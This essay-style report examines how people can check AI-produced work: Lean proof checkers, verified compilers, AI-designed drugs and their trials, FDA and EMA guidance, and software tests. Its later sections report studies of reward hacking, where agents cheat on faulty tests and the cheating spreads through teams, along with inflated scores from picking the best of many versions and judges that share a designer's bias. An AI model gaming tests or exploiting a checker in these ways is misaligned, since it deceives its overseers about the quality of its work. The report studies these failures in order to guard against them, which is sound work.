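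Since then the Lean team has added a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under close human supervision. The assurance is partly circular, because Lean's own kernel checked con-leche's proof. The proof also assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. To reduce the risk from compiler faults, the team made a second version in another programming language, since the same fault is unlikely to occur in both. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, the Lean community used con-leche to check it.

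In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a worry behind this work, that an AI agent might find it easier to exploit a fault in the checker than to write the proof. Breitner, who supervised the building of con-leche, has not yet seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. If agents did start trying, the number of failed attempts would matter again, because an agent that keeps submitting proofs until one passes is also searching the checker for faults.

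### Programs that come with a proof

The same arrangement works for software, as George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes. A computer's owner who wants to run a stranger's program publishes a safety policy, for instance that the program may read and write only its own memory. The stranger sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The receiving computer derives from the program's text a logical statement that, if true, means the program obeys the policy, and a small checker confirms that the proof establishes that statement. If someone alters the program in transit, either the proof fails the check or the altered program still obeys the policy.

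A safety policy covers only a few dangers, and a program that obeys it may still calculate interest wrongly. A verified program comes with a proof that it does everything in a written specification, and AI has made such proofs much less work to produce. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026) describes a compiler for which the AI tool Claude Code wrote all the code and all the proofs. John Levine, who circulated the paper's abstract, thought it "a wee bit aggressive" to suggest that the proofs make testing unnecessary.

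A small example shows why testing might still be useful. Suppose the bank from earlier sections asks an AI for a program that moves money between accounts. The specification requires that for every amount x:

new sender balance = old sender balance − x

new recipient balance = old recipient balance + x

Suppose the specification for a money-transfer program says that the total across all accounts must stay the same, so the program can neither create money nor destroy it. The AI writes two lines of code and a proof, and the checker accepts the proof. Anna has £100 and Ben has £900. Anna asks to send Ben −£500. The program subtracts −500 from Anna's balance, leaving her with £600, and adds −500 to Ben's, leaving him with £400. The total is still £1,000, so the program has met its specification, but Anna has taken £500 from Ben.

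The missing requirement is that x must be greater than zero. Once the bank adds it, the AI can no longer prove the old program correct and has to write a better one. The bank may then notice that Anna can still send more than she has. The program could also copy every customer's balance to a public web page without breaking any of these rules. Each gap is easy to fix once somebody has noticed it, but a checker can't determine whether the list of requirements is complete. A commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that what people want may differ from what they ask for, which may in turn differ from what someone else writes in Lean.

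Experience with real verified software is similar. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), spent months looking for bugs in three verified systems and found 16. The bugs came from wrong assumptions about the unverified parts, such as the operating system or the network, and none was in the protocols at the core of the proofs. It is encouraging that the search found nothing wrong with what the proofs covered, but users of those systems would still have encountered the 16 bugs.

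In September 2026 Trail of Bits reported on its review of the Miden VM, a system that lets someone prove that they ran a program correctly without revealing their private data. The company's AI agents had spent six months preparing for the review by building analysis tools and a model of the VM in Lean. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) reports that this work produced 95 machine-checked proofs that procedures in Miden's core library are correct. The tools also found security faults, including a failure to check an input supplied by the person running the software, which would have let a dishonest user forge digital signatures and steal from account holders.

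The proofs are compatible with the faults because they cover a large component of the library, not all of it. They are also about the Lean model, so they apply to the real machine only if the model matches it. A customer told only that the library had 95 proofs would not know whether they covered the signature check.

The tools that verify programs can also have faults. Many rely on solvers, large programs that answer logical questions automatically and are harder to inspect than a small kernel. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* reports that a misplaced check in cvc5, a widely used solver, could have invalidated the verification of programs like those that run on Miden. TBTL found the fault while testing its own verifier, and fixed it.

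### Is checking easier than designing?

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it, with proofs as one case. Most computer scientists believe that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but very hard to find. Comparing two smartphones takes far less skill than building one, and reviewing a research paper, though difficult, is less work than writing it. If this also holds for AI safety research, people could hand much of that research to AI and check the results with help from other AI systems.

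In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that no AI output is both powerful enough to avert a catastrophe and simple enough for people to check before they use it. He reasons that a very capable AI's output would take effect through a long chain of real-world events, which people could not foresee by inspecting the output.

Wentworth doubts even the everyday examples, and has often cited single-hose portable air conditioners, including in *Preregistration: Air Conditioner Test* (2022). These machines blow hot air out of the building, which draws warm outside air in through gaps elsewhere. Buyers feel the cold air at the front and are satisfied. They could easily check for the problem, but only if they already knew about it.

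For proofs, Leike is right by a wide margin. More than 700 people have contributed to Mathlib since 2017, and con-leche checks all 2.5 million lines in about 100 seconds. Nobody has to understand how the AI found a proof, even when the proof is far beyond what a person could read. But the work left to people can still be hard, as Axiom's thousands of lines of definitions show. Yudkowsky has considered an AI that may output only checked proofs. He objects that nobody knows which theorem to ask it to prove to make the world safe.

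With programs, the work is divided more evenly between designer and checker. Once the bank has a complete specification, checking a proof that the program meets it is much easier than writing the program. But deciding whether the specification is complete takes much the same knowledge of what can go wrong as designing the program well. A dishonest designer also has an advantage, because they need the bank to overlook only one requirement. Even when checking is easier than designing, it can still take too long. Six months of preparation may be reasonable for software that protects people's money, but few companies could spend that long on each change their agents make.

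Open-ended plans are the hardest case for Leike. Suppose an AI proposes how a country should generate its electricity for the next 30 years. Reviewers can check the arithmetic and the assumed fuel prices, but they cannot state "this will turn out well" as a theorem, because the result depends on voters, suppliers and neighbouring countries. They can still reject bad plans. If one reviewer notices that the plan leaves the country without power on windless winter nights, the others can confirm it in an afternoon.

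Approving a plan is much harder, since reviewers may find no fatal flaw only because nobody thought of the right question. The owner of Wentworth's garage fusion generator was in this position. AI reviewers could think of more questions, as Leike hopes, but a reviewer trained like the designer may overlook the same things. Yudkowsky's claim that no sufficiently powerful output can be checked is much stronger than these examples support. They do suggest that reviewers should ask for more than the plan itself, such as a record of the options the AI considered and why it rejected them. That would at least give reviewers a place to start looking for flaws.

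## Medicines designed with AI

A drug company tests a medicine by giving it to people under controlled conditions and comparing their outcomes with those of people who did not take it. Regulators rely mainly on such tests, and they apply the same ones whether a chemist or an AI system designed the molecule. The tests cannot prove that a medicine is safe in the way that Lean's kernel can confirm a theorem, because nobody has a complete description of the human body to reason from.

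Rentosertib has probably advanced further in development than any other drug for which AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. According to its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), one AI system picked a protein called TNIK as a promising target and another generated a molecule to block it. The table shows what has happened to the molecule since.

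| Stage | Main question | Rentosertib |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal studies | Does it affect the disease, and is it safe enough to try in people? | Reduced scarring in several organs in animals |
| Phase I | How do people tolerate it, and how does the body process it? | 78 healthy volunteers, plus a separate trial in China |
| Phase II | Are there signs that it works, and at what dose? | 71 patients for 12 weeks |
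| Phase III | Does it work well enough to justify its risks? | 320 patients planned, for 52 weeks |
| After approval | Does it cause rare or slow harm? | Not yet reached |

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* covers the animal studies and the phase I trials. The developers took about 18 months to go from choosing the target to nominating a molecule for development.

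In phase II, neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was receiving the drug and who a placebo. The trial was mainly meant to check safety, and side effects were about as common in every group. The researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath. Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF*, an account by the developers, reports that patients on 60 mg once a day gained 98 millilitres on average, while those on placebo lost 20.

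These groups had only 18 and 17 patients. By a rough calculation from the published margins of error, the difference between them was 119 millilitres, with a 95% confidence interval from about −11 to 248, so chance could still explain it. The 60 mg group also had the best result of three dose groups. Phase III should give a much clearer answer. Its main measure is how fast patients' lung capacity declines over a year, according to Respiratory Therapy. Insilico Medicine announced in September 2026 that the first patient had received a dose.

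A phase III trial is close to an ideal held-out test, because its results did not exist when the AI designed the molecule and the company has to choose the main measure of success in advance. The number of candidates rejected along the way therefore matters much less. Insilico makes and tests 60 to 200 molecules per programme, which is enough for a useless one to pass a laboratory screen by luck, but passing that way does not make it more likely to work in patients.

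At the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug still has about a 2.5% chance of appearing to beat the placebo by luck, so if companies tested 20 such drugs, there would be a 40% chance of at least one false success. Regulators can find out about the other 19 trials because companies have to register most trials publicly, but they have no similar register of the molecules that an AI discarded.

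### How AI-designed drugs have fared

The next important decision concerns zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill owned by the Japanese company Takeda. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is due to rule on it in mid-March 2027. In a direct comparison, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients by week 16, against 14% for Sotyktu, an approved drug that acts on the same protein.

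If the FDA approves zasocitinib, people will disagree about whether to call it the first AI-designed medicine. Graham Heap, who leads the programme at Takeda, told Dermatology Times that AI had greatly increased the number of compounds researchers could design and screen. But IntuitionLabs, a software company, traces the molecule to work that began around 2016 at the companies Nimbus and Schrödinger, which used physics to calculate how tightly candidates would bind to a well-established target. The review *Current status of computational approaches for small molecule drug discovery* also describes this work as structure-based design, which means fitting a molecule to the known shape of a protein.

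Chemists have used computers in this way for decades. *Integrative Computational Chemistry Approaches in Modern Drug Discovery* lists approved drugs going back to captopril, a blood-pressure medicine from 1981. Statistical models that predict a molecule's effects from its structure are older still, and *AI in drug design* dates the first to the 19th century. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* proposes distinguishing between drugs that AI designed from scratch, drugs that it helped to improve, and existing drugs for which it found a new use. The last group includes baricitinib, an arthritis drug that an AI system identified as a possible treatment for COVID-19.

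Even rentosertib's status as an AI-designed drug is open to some dispute. The law firm Steptoe points out in *The Weekly Inference* that Insilico's two patents on the drug name only human inventors. This is weak evidence about how much the AI did, since a US court ruled in 2022 that only people can be inventors. Calling a drug AI-designed doesn't change what a trial can establish about it, but it does affect any claim about how often AI-designed drugs succeed.

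The best-known figures on success in clinical trials come from a 2024 analysis, which *Redefining drug discovery* summarises. By the end of 2023, 24 AI-derived molecules had completed phase I and 21 had succeeded, a rate of 88%, compared with a historical industry rate of 40% to 65%. With only 24 molecules, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 68%. The phase II success rate was about 40%, based on even fewer drugs.

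It would make sense for medicines designed with AI to do well in phase I trials but only about average in phase II. Phase I mostly tests whether people tolerate a molecule and how their bodies process it, which depend partly on chemical properties that a designer can optimise. Phase II tests whether blocking the chosen protein helps patients, which depends on how well researchers understand the disease. *Computer-aided drug discovery* warns against treating the AI-assisted drugs now in trials as evidence that AI improves clinical success rates, because all of them also needed extensive work by chemists and pharmacologists.

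Several drugs have already failed. A treatment for the nerve disease ALS from Verge Genomics did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). IntuitionLabs lists other failures, including BenevolentAI's BEN-2293, which did not work well enough, and DSP-1181. In 2020, DSP-1181 became the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, but its developers dropped it two years later. Schrödinger stopped work on a cancer drug, SGR-2921, in August 2025 after it killed two patients.

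Nobody had to examine the AI's design process to discover that these drugs were unsuitable. But the two deaths are a reminder that testing a drug on people can harm them, while the bank's test of its interest program cannot. Regulators therefore review the laboratory and animal results before they allow a first human trial.

### What trials miss

Suppose 3,000 people take a new drug in trials and none of them has a serious reaction. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, 1,000 of them could have the reaction. A reaction that affects one person in 10,000 would have only a 26% chance of appearing in the trials.

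Takeda's results for zasocitinib cover nearly 3,000 patients, some of whom took a placebo or another drug. Trials of this size rarely end without a serious adverse event, because some people fall ill whatever they take. AJMC (2026) reports serious adverse events in 3% of patients on zasocitinib, under 1% on placebo and 1.5% on apremilast, an existing treatment. Takeda says the results are consistent with its earlier trials and raise no notable new concerns. Reviewers have to judge how many of these events the drug caused, and they can't do that from the count alone.

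The problem is worst when a drug slightly increases the risk of a common illness. Suppose 1% of patients have a heart attack in a year without the drug and 1.2% with it. In a one-year trial with 1,500 patients in each group, the researchers would expect 15 heart attacks without the drug and 18 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They would need more than 40,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect, yet among a million users the drug would cause 2,000 extra heart attacks a year.

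Trials can also end before slow harm appears. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a long trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In that trial, the increased risk became apparent only after about 18 months of treatment. Rentosertib's phase III trial will last a year, but patients may need to take the drug for the rest of their lives. People with psoriasis also often need treatment for decades.

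Trials also often exclude pregnant women, children and patients with serious kidney disease, partly to protect them and partly because other illnesses make the results harder to interpret. All 71 patients in rentosertib's phase II trial were in China. The developers believe these patients resemble patients elsewhere, and compare them with a group studied in the UK, but were also recruiting for a similar trial in the United States to check the result.

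After approval, regulators collect reports of side effects from doctors, patients and companies, but many side effects go unreported. The reports work best for detecting unusual reactions, such as sudden liver failure in healthy young adults. A doctor whose 70-year-old patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a new pill. Researchers can also compare the medical records of many users and non-users, but the two groups may differ in ways unrelated to the drug.

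An audit of the AI's design work probably would not fill many of these gaps. If nobody has data on how a drug affects pregnant women, the AI's logs will not contain any either. An audit might still find a useful warning. For example, the AI might have predicted that the molecule would also bind to a protein in the heart, and somebody might have dismissed the prediction. The audit would not establish that the drug harms the heart, but doctors running the trial would know to monitor patients' hearts more closely.

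### When AI supplies part of the evidence

The FDA's draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not AI that discovers drugs. Companies already use AI to reduce the number of animal studies, analyse trial data and process reports of side effects. The agency received more than 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023, according to its *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*.

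Regulators start to examine the AI when its output replaces part of the testing, apparently because its mistakes are then more likely to go unnoticed. If an AI system designs a useless molecule, the trials will probably reveal it. But if the system wrongly predicts that a molecule is harmless to the liver, and the company skips an animal study because of that prediction, nobody runs the test that might have caught the mistake.

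Regulators already treat evidence from human trials in a similar way. The FDA relies on the results a company submits instead of repeating the trial, and its inspectors visit some of the hospitals involved to compare those results with patients' records. Even a drug trial, the standard example of a product test, needs some auditing of how people carried it out.

The draft sets out a seven-step credibility assessment. A company (1) states the question the model will help answer, (2) defines the model's exact role, and (3) rates the risk. It then (4) plans how to show that the model is credible, (5) carries out the plan, (6) documents the results and any departures from the plan, and (7) decides whether the model is good enough for its role.

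The risk rating combines how much the decision depends on the model with how bad a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's two hypothetical examples, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in earlier trials spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose. The company wants to use an AI model to decide who can safely go home. The model alone would make the decision and a mistake could kill someone, so the FDA rates the risk as high.

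In the other example, an AI system analyzes pictures of every vial of an injectable drug to check that it contains the right amount. A wrong amount could lead to a dosing error, so the consequences are again serious. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch by another method before releasing the batch. Because of this independent check, the FDA rates the model's influence as low and the overall risk as medium.

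For a high-risk model, the FDA may want to know a great deal about how the developers made it:

- where the training data came from, how people labelled it and why it suits the purpose
- how the developers trained the model, including whether they started from one that somebody else had trained
- how they kept the test data separate from the data used for development, for instance by taking it from a different clinical trial
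- how they checked the code and tracked changes to it.

For some low-risk models, the FDA may ask for very little of this. If a model is not credible enough, the company can do more to establish its credibility or add other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model. In the hospital example, a doctor could examine each patient before sending them home. More testing can therefore replace some scrutiny of the process, provided the tests do not share the model's errors.

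Henderson reports in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* that the FDA had not finalized the guidance by July 2026, more than a year after the comment period closed. Even a final version would not be legally binding, although companies have good reason to follow the advice of the agency that approves their drugs.

In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published ten principles, which are not binding either. Like the draft guidance, EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) recommends that companies define what a model is for and match their checks to the risk. It also recommends traceable, verifiable records of where data came from, how people processed it and what analytical decisions they made. The principles go further than the draft by recommending plain-language information for users and patients, but they contain no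 worked examples or method of rating risk.

The two agencies differ more over drug discovery. Henderson notes that the FDA's draft excludes it but the EMA's framework does not. In a 2024 paper, the EMA reasoned that the risk from a poor discovery model often falls mainly on the company using it, but that stricter principles should apply if the model's results become part of the evidence submitted for approval. In practice this is close to the FDA's position, because the FDA's draft would also cover a discovery model that starts to supply safety evidence.

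A company may not know in advance which of its models will end up in that position. It could use a prediction to help a chemist choose between two molecules in 2026, then cite the same prediction in 2028 to justify skipping an animal study. By then it may be too late to reconstruct the training data, and Henderson observes that many discovery tools, especially generative ones, were never built to the documentation standard regulators expect. Keeping the records from the start would be a simple precaution.

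### Why regulators inspect factories as well

A successful trial provides evidence about the tablets used in it. Patients will take tablets from other batches, which the manufacturer may make years later with ingredients from a new supplier. The manufacturer tests samples from each batch, but it can test only a small share of the tablets because most tests destroy them.

Suppose a manufacturer tests 100 tablets from a batch of two million and finds nothing wrong. If it chose them at random, up to about 3% of the batch, or 60,000 tablets, could still be defective. Testing more would help, but the manufacturer would also have to know which defects to look for. These limits help explain the rule that nobody can test quality into a product. The FDA expects manufacturers to build it in. US law treats a drug as adulterated if the factory did not follow good manufacturing practice, even if nothing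 is wrong with the drug itself.

Heparin, a blood thinner made from pig intestines, shows how a harmful product can pass tests that check only for the right properties. In early 2008, American hospitals reported sudden, severe reactions in patients who had received it. The FDA received reports of dozens of deaths, though it could not establish that the drug had caused every one. Investigators traced the problem to ingredients from China that contained a cheaper substance resembling heparin. The contaminated batches had passed the standard tests of the time, which did not distinguish the two substances.

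The FDA had never inspected the Chinese plant that supplied the ingredient, because it had confused the plant with another of a similar name. When inspectors did go there, they found that the plant had no adequate system for evaluating its suppliers. An earlier inspection might have prompted improvements, but it might not have revealed the contamination, which probably happened further up the supply chain. Once chemists had identified the contaminant, they developed tests to detect it, and the FDA published the methods for other manufacturers and regulators to use.

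In 2018, valsartan, a common blood-pressure drug, from a Chinese manufacturer was found to contain small amounts of a nitrosamine, one of a family of chemicals of which many probably cause cancer. The contamination appears to have been accidental. The manufacturer had changed its production process several years earlier, and a side reaction in the new process produced the nitrosamine. The manufacturer did not test for it because nobody expected it to be there. A customer noticed an unexplained signal while testing for leftover solvents, and recalls followed in many countries.

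The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose of the affected valsartan every day for four years, one extra case of cancer might occur among them over their lifetimes. A clinical trial would have had almost no chance of detecting this, since thousands of those people would develop cancer anyway. Factory inspections had not revealed the impurity either. The records showed the process change, but neither the company nor the regulators had understood that the change could produce a nitrosamine.

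Regulators responded by asking companies to review how each of their medicines was made, work out whether a nitrosamine could form, and test for it wherever that seemed possible. Tests were still needed to find which medicines were contaminated, but no one could choose the right tests without knowing the chemistry of the process.

The same could happen with an AI-designed process. Suppose an AI finds a cheaper way to make an old drug, and the new tablets pass every existing test. The manufacturer chose those tests with the old process in mind, so they may not detect an impurity that only the new process produces. A chemist who can see the new sequence of reactions might be able to predict the impurity. If the company provides only the finished tablets, the chemist has to guess what to look for.

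## Software whose tests are not independent of its author

Software tests, unlike the results of a drug trial, often exist while the AI is still designing the product. The AI may be able to run them any number of times, and it may have written them itself.

Suppose the bank's interest program has passed all 400 of its tests. The AI may have kept changing the code until the tests passed, without making the program correct. It may have written 50 versions and submitted the one that scored best on those tests. Or the same kind of AI may have written the program, the tests and the review, and misread the rounding rule each time. In all three cases, the test report would look the same as if the program were correct.

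### Writing code to pass the tests

Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Ordinary tests measure it poorly because correct programs and programs that exploit the flaw can both pass.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) avoided this problem by giving agents programming tasks in which one visible test required a wrong answer. A correct program would fail that test, so an agent could pass every test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and accept the failure, or stop and report the faulty test. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and registered each design in advance.

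In the team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. The system automatically marked any work that passed the visible tests as accepted, including the cheats. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
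| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The model was the same in every row. Someone who tested it on its own would have measured a cheating rate of 7% and might have thought it safe to use in a team.

The wording of the instructions also mattered. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen another agent do it. Warnings helped mainly if they came early. After an honest teammate warned about the faulty test, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat in the record was unmarked, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it.

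Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so starting a new session may be an easy precaution.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results are therefore strong evidence that cheating can spread, but they don't reliably show how often it does in companies' own teams of agents.

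An auditor with access to the team's shared record could find the first accepted cheat and work out which agents had seen it. Someone reading only the finished code might also notice a cheat, but would have to check every program.

### Picking the best of many versions

A designer that tries many changes and keeps the ones that score best can produce a misleading score without cheating. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) prove this for self-improving AI systems in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, but the argument applies to any designer that works this way.

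Suppose a program reads the dates on scanned invoices and gets 70% of them right. An AI makes 99 changes, tests each new version on the same 500 invoices, and keeps a change whenever the new version beats the best score so far. None of the changes helps. Every version would get 70% right in the long run, but each succeeds on different invoices, so on a test of this size their scores vary by luck, with a standard deviation of about 2 points.

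In symbols, the score of version c is

r(c) = u(c) + e(c)

where u is the version's true quality and e is its luck on the test. Here u is the same for every version. The original program and the 99 changed versions give 100 scores. The AI accepts a version only if its score is the highest so far, and since all the versions are equally good, the chance of this is 1/2 for the second score, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The expected number of accepted changes is

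1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The AI ends up with the version that has the highest of the 100 scores. If luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, that score is on average 2.51 standard deviations, or about 5 points, above the true quality. The program appears to have improved from 70% to 75% in about four steps, but it would still get 70% of new invoices right.

| Useless changes tried | Changes accepted, on average | False gain with a noise of 2 points | True gain |
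|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.9 | 4.0 points | 0 |
| 99 | 4.2 | 5.0 points | 0 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 6.5 points | 0 |

This calculation assumes that each version's luck is independent of the others'. In practice, two versions that differ by a few lines will get mostly the same invoices right, so the false gain is likely to be smaller. If all the versions had exactly the same luck, the AI would accept no changes. Chen and colleagues point out that studies of well-known machine learning benchmarks and competitions found less of this effect than worst-case theory predicts. But in one set of experiments they cite, up to 20.7% of the changes that existing evaluation methods accepted were not real improvements, and a stricter rule for accepting changes reduced this to zero.

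A tester can remove the false gain without auditing the design process by running the final version on invoices that played no part in choosing it. However, a customer who receives only the score of 75% cannot tell whether it came from fresh invoices. The developer could also estimate the false gain by repeating the whole search with changes that cannot help and measuring how much the score rises.

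### When the checker shares the designer's bias

Fresh test cases do not help if the grader makes the same mistakes as before. This matters most for qualities that are hard to test by running the program, such as whether its error messages are clear. Developers often use an AI model to judge such qualities.

The second proposition of Chen and colleagues concerns a judge that guides the design work and a separate checker that evaluates the result. Let b(c) be the judge's bias in favour of version c. The checker repeats a fraction λ of that bias, and its other errors average out to zero. On average, the checker then overstates the improvement by

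λ × (b(final version) − b(first version))

Suppose an AI rewrites a program's error messages, and the judge scores long messages higher whether or not they are clear. Over many accepted changes, the messages grow longer but no clearer, until this bias has raised their score by 6 points. A checker with half the judge's bias (λ = 0.5) will show a gain of 3 points. A checker with all of it will show 6 points, and one with none will correctly show no gain. Grading ten times as many messages would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the error caused by a shared bias.

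The overstatement can also grow as accepted changes accumulate. If each one adds at least half a point of bias, a checker that shares half the bias will overstate the gain by at least a quarter of a point per accepted change.

It is hard to know how much bias two AI models share, because models from different companies may have the same preferences, while one model may judge differently under new instructions. Chen and colleagues cite a case in which a model learned to produce wrong answers that its own judge accepted, and judges from other model families also accepted them. They recommend comparing the checker with a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's bias, such as a panel of experts or a test that runs the program.

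Many systems have no independent reference to test against. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examined 21 systems that automate research and classified 15 as strongly dependent on internal checks, such as self-review, related models or benchmark scores. The classification is the researchers' own, and their paper argues for more outside checking. It also describes better designs, including one that confirms its candidate drugs with laboratory experiments before treating them as valid.

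Agents also write tests for their own repairs. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines repairs meant to make software run faster. For most merged repairs that came with tests, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not show that the repair had done anything. Only one repair in nine included a performance test.

### Programs that work but are not secure

A program can do everything its user asked for and still let an attacker in. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), Wu, Ge and colleagues at the National University of Singapore and the Chinese company Alibaba built 450 programming tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the software should do and never mentioned security. The researchers then ran two sets of hidden tests on the resulting programs, one to check that they worked and another to attack them.

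The six agents wrote working programs for 74% to 91% of the tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote programs that were both working and secure for only 25%.

In one task, an agent built on the model Kimi K3 had to write a service for importing files. It tested its work quite carefully, but only for the kinds of problem it had thought of. It wrote 27 checks, found and fixed a bug, and ended with 33 checks. The service then passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it trusted the contents of uploaded files too much.

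Part of the problem was that the original instructions didn't ask for secure code. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for it, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs that both worked and were secure rose from 25% to 46%. The sentence did little to reduce faults that depend on an unstated policy, such as which personal data a program should withhold. An auditor who read the original instructions could at least have noticed that they didn't mention security.

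These figures do not mean that three-quarters of AI-written software is insecure, because every task came from a case in which somebody had already made a security mistake, and the researchers favoured difficult cases. The same applies to an earlier benchmark in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), where the agent with the most working solutions solved 57% of 186 tasks but only 11.8% securely. One of its programs checked passwords correctly but answered faster in some cases than in others. This difference could help an attacker discover which usernames exist, and a test that checked only the program's answers would not detect it.

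Other studies report much smaller gaps. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), Claude Code with the Sonnet 5.5 model wrote working programs in 94.2% of attempts at 48 tasks, and programs that were both working and secure in 86.7%. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026) reports that actively insecure code was rare when recent Claude models wrote software for four business uses, but the researchers found more faults in the same files after they lengthened the list they searched with.

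Faults are also common in software already in use. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) reports at least one vulnerability in 91% of the publicly available applications it covers, all built largely by prompting an AI. To judge how much of this is due to AI, one would need the same figure for similar applications written by people.

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 380,800 short programs written by 32 models. In every model family, the newest flagship wrote more secure code than the first one tested. Still, between 13% and 28% of the programs from the newest flagships worked but were insecure. An upgrade can also make code less secure, as when GPT-5.6 Luna did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 weaknesses that the researchers examined most closely.

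Two weaknesses were common in almost every model, whichever company had trained it. One was a failure to clean outside text before writing it to a log, which lets an attacker forge entries. Santos de Moura and colleagues describe this as a blind spot shared across the field. A company that asked a second model to write the same program could easily get the same fault.

### Code that maintainers would reject

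Software can also pass its tests and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain it. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three open-source projects to review 296 changes written by AI. Most of the changes had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in such projects. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

Maintainers do not always agree, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted 68% of these. After adjusting for that rate, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other parts of the software, and others were too long or ignored the project's conventions.

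METR does not treat this as a fixed limit on what AI can do. The models were from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt at each problem, whereas a human programmer could have revised the work after feedback. But a company relying on the test scores would have considerably overestimated how much of the code was ready to use.

### How much better tests can fix

For several of these failures, the right remedy is better product tests, not audits of the design process.

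Held-out tests remove the false gain from picking the best of many versions. They should also catch most code that an agent wrote only to satisfy the visible tests, and Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests. Developers have to keep replacing these tests, because a test is no longer held out once its results are used to choose a version. Hidden tests also find only the kinds of fault they check for. Wu and colleagues hid all their functional tests, and most of the programs that passed were still insecure.

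Tests by an independent author can expose a misreading that the AI repeated in its own tests. If a bank employee works out 20 interest payments by hand, the rounding mistake will probably show up within minutes. But independent authors overlook things too. The tests in SWE-bench Verified came from real software projects, not from the agents, yet Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* that 18.6% of the agents' changes that had passed those tests failed a stronger set.

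Independent tests can also be too strict. OpenAI has warned that tests written for one particular change may reject other correct solutions. When Shen and colleagues rechecked 60 changes that the stronger tests had rejected, they judged eight to be correct. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) describes a program that failed a functional test because it required passwords of at least eight characters and the test used one with five, so an agent would have to allow weak passwords to pass.

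Independent reviewers can notice problems that nobody wrote a test for. Shen and colleagues, some of whom develop an AI review tool, had three Claude models review 90 software changes, running each model at three levels of effort. All 90 changes had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong. On average, the reviewers rejected 41% of the wrong changes and 9% of the correct ones. More effort helped, but even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong changes.

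Suppose that 17 of every 100 changes that pass their tests are wrong, which is close to the rate for the project in this study. An average AI reviewer would catch seven of the 17, let ten through, and reject about seven of the 83 good changes. Reviewers may perform somewhat better than this, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the failed test checked.

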